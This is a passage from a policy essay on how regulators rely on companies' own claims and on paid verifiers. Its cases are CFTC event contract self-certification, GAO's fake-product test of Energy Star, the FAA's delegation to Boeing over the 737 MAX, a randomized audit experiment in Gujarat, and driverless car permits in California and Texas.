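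The increase has also made the filings harder to check. In June 2026 the CFTC began to accept one filing for several contracts. In July its staff complained about broad templates that combined many possible contracts in one certification, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). When a template doesn't describe each contract, staff cannot easily tell whether the exchange has properly considered how each one will settle, so the notice is much less useful to the agency.

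### Election and sports contracts

In June 2023 Kalshi, an exchange that specializes in event contracts, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC asked Kalshi to suspend them, opened a review, and banned them that September as gaming and unlawful activity contrary to the public interest. A year later, a federal district court threw out the ban. It held that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so it did not consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. Self-certification did not let Kalshi launch the contracts quickly, because the agency was willing to act, and the court's ruling implies that the agency was wrong to block them for that year.

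The outcome was different for sports contracts. In December 2020 the exchange ErisX certified contracts on National Football League games. The CFTC began a review eight days later, and ErisX withdrew the contracts the day before the review was due to end. One commissioner later said that staff had drafted an order banning them. When other exchanges, including Kalshi and Crypto.com, listed sports contracts, the CFTC supported the exchanges. It backed Crypto.com in an appeal against Nevada, and in October 2026 it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi.

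The exchanges and the CFTC disagree with several states about whether these contracts were ever lawful. A 2011 CFTC regulation says that exchanges "shall not list" contracts involving gaming. A Nevada federal court document from October 2025, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*, describes this as a general prohibition "on the front end", with the CFTC's review as a later check. On that reading, a contract that involves gaming breaks the rule from the day an exchange lists it. The CFTC argues that the 2010 law lets it ban such contracts only after considering each one, so a contract stays lawful until the agency bans it. A critic quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC's Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps* objects that the agency is presenting its failure to enforce the regulation as a legal principle.

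The courts also have to decide whether federal law overrides state gambling laws. The federal appeals court for New Jersey ruled for Kalshi in 2026. In August the appeals court for Nevada ruled that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*). The appeals court for New York has also ruled against Kalshi (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog cheers appeals court losses for Kalshi*, 2026). Three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court in early November (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). By then Utah prosecutors had charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies.

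Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets, which offer event contracts of all kinds, exceeded $25 billion in 2025. A ruling against sports contracts would now affect established companies and their customers, whereas in 2020 it would have affected a single filing. Self-certification made this growth possible, although CFTC could have started a review of the later contracts as it did with ErisX's.

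The CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It will take effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The June proposal for this rule listed factors for judging whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. In that proposal, the CFTC also acknowledged that contracts it would later ban might trade during its review, and that it would then have to close out customers' positions. It would still ask exchanges to suspend trading, but it believes the law does not require them to agree. A separate proposal from October would write the CFTC's claim of exclusive authority over event contracts into its regulations, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify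 Prediction Market Authority*. The Supreme Court could still reject that claim.

### The exchanges' case for speed

Exchanges argued for faster listing long before sports contracts existed. In 1982 an official of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress that the approval process was "very costly and time consuming". The head of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said that the market should decide whether a lawful contract was useful. A CFTC advisory committee had similarly argued in 1976 that officials would struggle to predict which contracts would serve an economic purpose, and that a failed experiment does little harm because a contract nobody wants doesn't trade.

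The exchanges have a reasonable case. CFTC has found no case before 2000 in which it rejected a contract for lacking an economic purpose, so that part of the review seems to have taken time without blocking any contracts. Some event contracts are also useful. Diercks, Katz and Wright, in a Federal Reserve paper that CFTC cites, found that prices on Kalshi may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than forecasts from surveys or traditional financial contracts. Former senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the 2010 restriction, said then that Super Bowl contracts would serve only for gambling, but in 2026 she told CFTC that the game has "strong commercial value".

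But new products also reached the market when the CFTC had to approve them first. In the 1980s and 1990s it approved futures on stock indexes, catastrophe insurance and temperatures. The committee's argument covers only contracts that fail, but a contract that turns out to be illegal gambling may be very popular, and the more people trade it, the more it costs to unwind.

In 2010 an exchange called Media Derivatives asked the CFTC to approve contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue before listing them, although it could have certified them itself. Film studios objected, and Congress took notice. The CFTC approved the contracts in June, after about three months, and found that film companies could use them to manage risk. A month later Congress banned all such contracts, before any had traded. Because of the wait, no customer had a position to close, but the established film industry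 also had time to block a product that the regulator considered useful.

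## Who checks the claims: Energy Star, Boeing and pollution auditors in Gujarat

CFTC staff can judge much of a futures contract by reading its terms. But to judge a freezer's electricity use or an aircraft's control software, someone has to test the product or study its design. An approval that depends on such claims needs a checker, whose honesty depends partly on who employs, chooses and pays them. Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims for years. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired outside auditors to measure their pollution, and researchers ran an experiment in which someone else did the hiring.

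### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

EPA started Energy Star in 1992, and the Department of Energy later joined in running it. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. The label was voluntary, but it was worth money because federal agencies generally had to buy labeled products or ones with a similar federal designation, and households could claim tax credits or state rebates for some labeled products.

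To get the Energy Star label, a company signed a partnership agreement and sent in a form reporting the product's energy use and certifying that it met the standard. Most categories required no outside test. EPA's inspector general had found that a company could label and sell a product before sending in any results, so the program came close to self-executing approval.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators tested these controls by setting up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with made-up energy figures that met the standards. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

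| Invented product | What should have raised questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | Ran on gasoline and was the size of a small generator | Approved, no questions asked |
| Room air cleaner | Website photo showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
| Dehumidifier | Claimed to be 20% more efficient than the best listed rival | Approved after the "company" confirmed the figure by email |
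| Computer monitor | Nothing obvious | Approved within 30 minutes |
| Ventilating fan | Claimed a test that the named laboratory had never done | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Had no certification from a designated laboratory | Rejected |
| "Electric office hammer" | Its name | No answer |

One of the investigators told Graham that the team started with fairly common products and moved on to odd ones when those were approved (*Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*). EPA officials said the online system used for the clock flagged only unusual energy figures. The clock's figures were plausible, so probably nobody read the description, which included the words "surprisingly quiet".

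Energy Star approved 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside check and rejected none of them. It rejected two of the four that needed one, and in both cases officials checked with the outside body instead of accepting the form. For the air cleaner, officials asked the fake company whether the product met a laboratory's ozone safety standard, accepted an emailed yes, and never contacted the laboratory. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that requiring outside testing does little unless someone confirms that the test took place.

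GAO's test measured how easily a company could get the label by lying, not how many real manufacturers lied. Most manufacturers have more to lose than a fake company, and their competitors test their products. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of them, though LG disputed the testing method in court. But competitors' checks work only after customers have bought the product. EPA's own tests of products on sale covered only high-volume categories. Some application forms warned that false statements were a crime, but they cited the wrong title of the US Code.

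Under a plan EPA had already made in December 2009, approved laboratories and trade organizations would test products in most categories before Energy Star listed them. GAO supported the plan. Appliances suit outside testing well because laboratories can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with standard methods and repeat each other's measurements. An agency can also buy a refrigerator from a store without warning the manufacturer, so the company cannot prepare a special one for the test.

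### How Boeing employees acted for the FAA

Aircraft are much harder to check. The FAA approves each design by issuing a type certificate, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The agency delegates part of this work to companies through its Organization Designation Authorization program. At Boeing, a unit of employees can make findings on the FAA's behalf. FAA (2026) describes the unit as "an independent group within the company".

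The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. The two crashes that followed are therefore evidence about government approval that relied on delegated checking, not about what happens when a company needs no approval.

Boeing applied for an amended certificate because the MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Larger engines made the MAX unstable in some situations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. A failure in a single sensor could trigger MCAS at the wrong time.

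Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of a system on the previous 737, so the agency did not give it much attention, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Boeing originally intended MCAS to prevent stalls at high speed. Late in development, it extended the system to low-speed stalls and greatly increased its power to push the nose down. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change.

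The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that FAA test pilots learned of the change in the final months of certification. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the MCAS safety assessment said he did not know of the change when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system. The staff who decided how much training pilots would need didn't know either. The FAA never received an analysis of how likely the aircraft's systems were to fail.

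The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The engineer who judged MCAS safe enough to leave to Boeing had an outdated understanding of the system. To delegate only low-risk items, an agency has to know which items are low-risk, and often only the company can tell it.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail the following January but never finalized its report. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board. More review by the agency therefore doesn't guarantee safety, even after a fatal crash.

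### What the official reviews concluded

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It blamed weaknesses in the process itself. FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on certifying changed products.

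The House committee's Democratic staff were harsher. After an 18-month investigation, they blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice within five months, the rules needed fixing. The metal hips raised a similar problem, since the FDA cleared them under the rules then in force.

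The inspector general also found undue pressure on delegated employees in the Boeing unit while the FAA was certifying the MAX. None of the cases directly concerned that aircraft, so the evidence is less direct than many accounts of the crashes suggest. There is stronger evidence that information about MCAS didn't reach the right people. The two problems may be connected, because employees under pressure have less reason to volunteer awkward facts, but the official findings don't establish that this happened with MCAS.

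Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced tests that the FAA itself ran after the crashes. The tests used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which was central to deciding whether the revised aircraft was safe.

None of this proves that delegation usually fails. The inspector general noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and companies did a growing share of the certification work in recent decades. But crashes are so rare that a delegated system can look sound for years while its checks get weaker. Regulators need another way to check whether the delegated employees are doing their job, such as rechecking a sample of their findings.

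### Boeing's delegated powers since the crashes

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The House investigation led to the bipartisan legislation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

The certification of a smaller version, the MAX 7, in August 2026 gives some idea of how the FAA now works. FAA (2026) reports that the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and other novel or safety-critical areas. The process took almost a decade, and AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the new law's requirements. But Boeing also spent some of that time redesigning an anti-ice system that could overheat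 the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

The FAA has been returning a different power to Boeing, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes. The agency withdrew it for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and on July 20, 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all of them for both models. It had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

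Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of checkers, because both checked planes from the same production lines. But Boeing's employees knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results. The comparison is good evidence that they can match government inspectors while the agency is watching closely. It is weaker evidence of how they will perform in a few years, so the FAA should keep repeating some of the checks without notice.

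Government inspectors at the end of the production line can also miss defects. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair, more than four years after the FAA had taken over the final checks on that model. In response, the agency capped Boeing's production, and by summer 2026 it had raised the cap from 38 planes a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, argues that inspectors freed from issuing certificates can look for defects earlier in production. His argument is reasonable as long as they spend the time that way.

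Airworthiness certificates, however, have little to do with what went wrong with MCAS, because an inspector who checks a finished plane against its approved design would not discover that the design itself is dangerous.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat used outside firms instead of company employees to check pollution. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring the more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited each plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state pollution control board. The plant chose the audit firm and paid it directly.

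The system had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But many auditors charged too little to have taken all the required samples. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as $200.

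The board barely used the reports because it considered them unreliable. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to new rules for two years. The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

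Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

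Near the end of the second year, the colleges took the same repeat readings at some of the plants audited under the old rules. The auditors there did not know anyone might check their work. The percentages below are approximate and come from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Plant hires its own auditor | Assigned, rechecked auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
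| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

A regulator who relied on the old audits would have thought that 85% of readings complied, when the true figure was 56%. The gap was even wider for particulate matter, fine material in the smoke from boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the repeat readings showed 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat readings also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Nobody has a reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors had apparently written down a number under the limit without measuring anything.

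The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore can't explain the result, since the same firms reported more truthfully under the new incentives.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports the reduction as 28%.

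The plants mainly cut water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been due to chance. The rise was small because most of the improvement came from very dirty plants that were still over the limit. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped these, the average reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

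The board's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When an inspection found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A truthful report of a small violation therefore carried little risk for a plant. About 10% of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study, so the threat was real for the worst polluters.

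Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They call these numbers far from definitive, because their figures for pollution damage may not fit these plants and their estimate of cleanup costs includes only capital spending.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee and academic auditors recheck some of the work, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives accuracy figures for the statewide system. Such figures would be useful because Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and recheckers might eventually collude.

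India's government issued national audit rules in August 2025 that also use randomized selection and bar auditors from projects in which they have a financial or professional interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

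### Who should choose and pay a verifier

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that a company should not choose and pay its own verifier, because the researchers assigned the audit rules at random and measured actual pollution separately. The old safeguards of rotation and recertification weren't enough. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar problem in finance, found by comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

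The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules probably depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody rechecks can pocket a higher fee without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work even if someone rechecks a few of its readings. And an assigned auditor may skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

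Rechecking has to be a stronger deterrent when more money is at stake. As in the earlier model of a firm deciding whether to comply, a verifier that cares only about money will stay honest only if the expected cost of being caught exceeds what a lenient report would earn it in future work. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned about $350 more per audit than the least accurate. That is very little compared with what a factory would pay to keep its electricity on, so random assignment and the fear of losing future work probably also mattered.

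Random assignment also requires interchangeable verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. Someone checking an aircraft's flight controls needs months to understand the design, and few qualified people work outside the manufacturers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a complicated business. That would help, but the longer a verifier stays with one company, the more chance they have to become friendly with it. There is also a shortage of qualified outsiders to check AI models.

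Rechecking was easy in Gujarat because two people can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the results. Safety assessments are harder to repeat, since two competent engineers may disagree about how quickly a pilot will react to a fault. An agency can still have a second team redo a sample of the assessments from the original data, then investigate any large disagreements. This costs much more than measuring a chimney's smoke again, so it makes the most sense for failures that could kill many people.

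Gujarat's reforms may also be harder to introduce elsewhere. According to 3ie, it helped that a court was already overseeing pollution control and that the board, the plants and the auditors all agreed the old system was failing. An industry happy with lenient auditors would have good reason to oppose the change.

Even an independent verifier needs the right information. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating MCAS worked for the government and, as far as the official reviews show, had no financial reason to favor Boeing. But he was judging a weaker version of the system than the one Boeing put in the aircraft. A rule on verifiers should therefore require the company to report every significant design change to them, and bar it from relying on their approval if it later makes such a change without reporting it.

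## Driverless cars under self-certification and under state permits

A US airline can't fly a new aircraft design until the FAA has approved it, even if Boeing employees did some of the checking. A carmaker can sell a new car in the US without government approval once it certifies that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests samples, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. The European Union uses type approval, under which a national authority must approve each model before it goes on sale.

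Self-certification suits brakes fairly well because the federal standard sets a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, and NHTSA can buy the car and repeat the test. Other standards cover equipment, such as mirrors, and how well the car protects people in a crash. None covers how well software drives, because regulators assumed a human driver whom a state would test and license. A company can therefore correctly certify a driverless car whose driving software no government has tested.

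States have had to fill this gap. California lets a company carry passengers only after officials have approved each stage of its testing, while Texas authorizes any operator that files the required statements about its cars.

### A taxi with no steering wheel

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Passengers cannot control it in an emergency, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

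Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab as meeting all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, instead petitioned NHTSA and got approval in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla's reading of the rules may be correct, but self-certification let the company act on it before anyone else had checked it. The public still can't check it, because the public version of Tesla's reply to 21 questions from NHTSA contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal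 Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

Tesla kept adding cars despite the audit. It had 573 Cybercabs on the Texas register at the end of October and 773 on November 17, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Federal regulators might also change the rules to allow robotaxis without steering wheels, according to CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026). That would settle the argument about the controls without testing the software that replaces them.

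### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for driverless testing and service since 2018. It tightened the process in April 2026, as described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A company with an ordinary-sized car now starts by testing it with a safety driver for 50,000 miles. It then applies to test without a driver and covers another 50,000 miles before it can apply for a deployment permit, which it needs for commercial service. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV decides whether to grant each permit.

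A company that wants to carry paying passengers must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission. CBS News reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, still depended on the commission for its San Diego plans after the DMV had approved a larger operating area.

The mileage requirement need not take long to meet. A fleet of 25 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. Writing the safety case and waiting for officials to review it probably take longer. So few miles are weak evidence of safety. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or one for every 75 million miles. Test drives of 50,000 miles can expose software that drives badly, but they can't show whether it will kill people less often than human drivers do.

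Few companies have completed all the stages. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver. Six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits for driverless deployment, though the paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. Some of the others may have failed for technical or financial reasons, so the small number does not show that officials were strict.

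Heavy trucks faced the longest wait because California banned driverless vehicles above about 10,000 pounds until it finished its new rules. The DMV published a first draft in August 2024 and adopted the final version 20 months later. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Before deployment, a truck company must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, though most of those miles can be outside California.

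### Authorization in Texas

Texas used to let companies run driverless cars commercially without asking or telling the state, as long as the cars met a short list of conditions in the law. This was a permit by rule without notice. *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, kept most of those conditions and added a state authorization, which companies have needed since May 28, 2026.

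Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out what the applicant must do. It gives its contact details and acknowledges in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey the state's traffic laws;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law;
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails;
- has a Texas registration and title; and
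- carries enough insurance.

The applicant must also certify that it has given the state police a plan explaining how emergency crews can reach the fleet's support staff, recognize when a car is driving itself, and move it off the road. The application is free. If it is complete, the department "shall approve" it under the law, and the authorization never expires. This is very close to self-certification with notice, because officials check the paperwork but cannot refuse a company whose cars they distrust.

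The two conditions that appear to cover driving quality require little. One is compliance with federal standards, which don't test how software drives. The other is a promise that the car can obey traffic laws. This is more relevant, but the law sets no test or maximum number of violations, so a car that stops for 99 school buses and illegally passes the hundredth is arguably still "capable" of obeying the law.

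Texas also relies on each company to classify its own technology. The law covers cars at Level 4, which can drive themselves without human supervision in certain conditions, or Level 5, which can do so anywhere. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reports that Tesla certified its vehicles as Level 4 after classifying them as Level 2, which requires human supervision. Tesla may well have improved the software enough to justify the new classification, but the law did not require anyone outside the company to confirm that.

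Texas opened its application system by April 21, 2026, more than five weeks before companies needed an authorization, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Companies already operating in the state did not have to stop and requalify. Tesla started its paid Austin service in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and moved to driverless service about seven months later, when it removed the monitors in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Waymo’s Texas Robotaxi Fleet Vastly Outnumbers Tesla’s, DMV Records Show*.

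One clear benefit of the new law is a public list of vehicles.

| Company | On the Texas register, May 28, 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 577 | 1,321 |
| Tesla | 42 | 1,507 |

Some registered cars may not yet be carrying passengers, so these numbers may overstate the fleets in service. Removing official delay saves little time while a product isn't ready, as Tesla's early rollout in Texas shows. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025, according to Insurance Journal. Texas required no approval at that time, yet Tesla had only 42 cars registered in the whole state five months after his deadline.

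### Stopping an unsafe fleet

When a state approves driverless cars on a company's word, its power to stop them later matters more. Texas gave its motor vehicles department this power, but the process is slow. The department can act against an operator for dangerous driving only if a car is not in safe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

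Suppose the department allows 14 days. If the company certifies within that time that it has corrected the fault and explains how, the department has no ground to suspend the authorization. The law doesn't require an independent test of the fix. If the company does nothing, the department issues a decision, but the company then has 10 days to request a review and the department has 10 more to complete it. The suspension could take effect 34 days after the first notice, and the cars could keep running until then. The company can then request a hearing. If the state's hearings office doesn't hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization returns automatically.

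The department may, however, suspend a company's authorization immediately if the company doesn't update a required document within 30 days of a material change. So Texas can halt a robotaxi company faster for an outdated document than for dangerous driving. Police can still ticket the company for traffic violations, and operating without authorization is a crime, with each day a separate offense. But cities can't impose their own rules on the cars.

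| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before service | Officials judge each stage | Officials check that the application is complete |
| Test miles, ordinary-sized car | 50,000 with a driver, then 50,000 without | None |
| Safety evidence | Safety case | Signed statements |
| Ground for limiting service | Public safety | Serious injury, actual or likely |
| Available limits | Fleet size, places, hours, speed, weather | Restriction, suspension or revocation after time to correct |

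Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a driverless-car company's permit, and it had acted against just two companies. In August 2023, days after state officials let General Motors' Cruise expand its robotaxi service, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down but could not order a smaller restriction, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new rules let the DMV order such a cut, or limit where and when cars may drive.

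The DMV used its new powers on Waymo in November 2026, when it barred the company's cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV said that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo could still serve city streets. The order led Waymo to restrict freeway driving across the country as a precaution (AFP, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*), including in Texas.

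### What Cruise left out

California's staged permits did not protect it from a company that hid the facts. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then drove on and dragged the person 20 feet.

According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. General Motors later stopped funding the service, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that it would not return.

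The DMV had approved Cruise's testing and service in advance but still depended on Cruise to explain what its car had done. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's flight control software. California could remove Cruise's driverless cars from service once it learned more, but the Texas law gives the state's department no separate power to suspend a company for misleading it about a crash. To suspend the company, the department would have to show that the cars were dangerous or that the company had left a required document out of date.

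California's own reporting rules also had gaps. Under the 2018 rules, companies had to send crash reports to the DMV while testing but not after they had a deployment permit. The DMV therefore required less information about cars carrying the public than about test cars, though it could see the crash reports companies sent to NHTSA. It learned about cars that stalled in traffic from social media and the news.

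Those stoppages can be serious even when they don't cause a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies in California must now report such stoppages, whatever permit they hold, and answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

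### Recalls that may not have worked

NHTSA can require recalls in every state, regardless of how the cars got permission to operate. For a robotaxi, a recall often means a software update, which can reach the whole fleet quickly but may not work.

Waymo finished installing an update in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and filed a recall the next month. A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked (Chen 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's fleet grew and people may have started watching for violations, so each car may not have passed buses more often, but the update clearly didn't eliminate the problem. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

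Construction zones have also caused repeated trouble. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The California freeway ban came five months later, and Waymo issued two more recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One involved closed freeway lanes, and the other involved cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but it did not yet have a fix.

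ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes two Waymo incidents in Texas before the state required authorization. In March 2026, a car tried to drive the wrong way into a Houston carpool lane, and in April another entered flood water elsewhere in the state.

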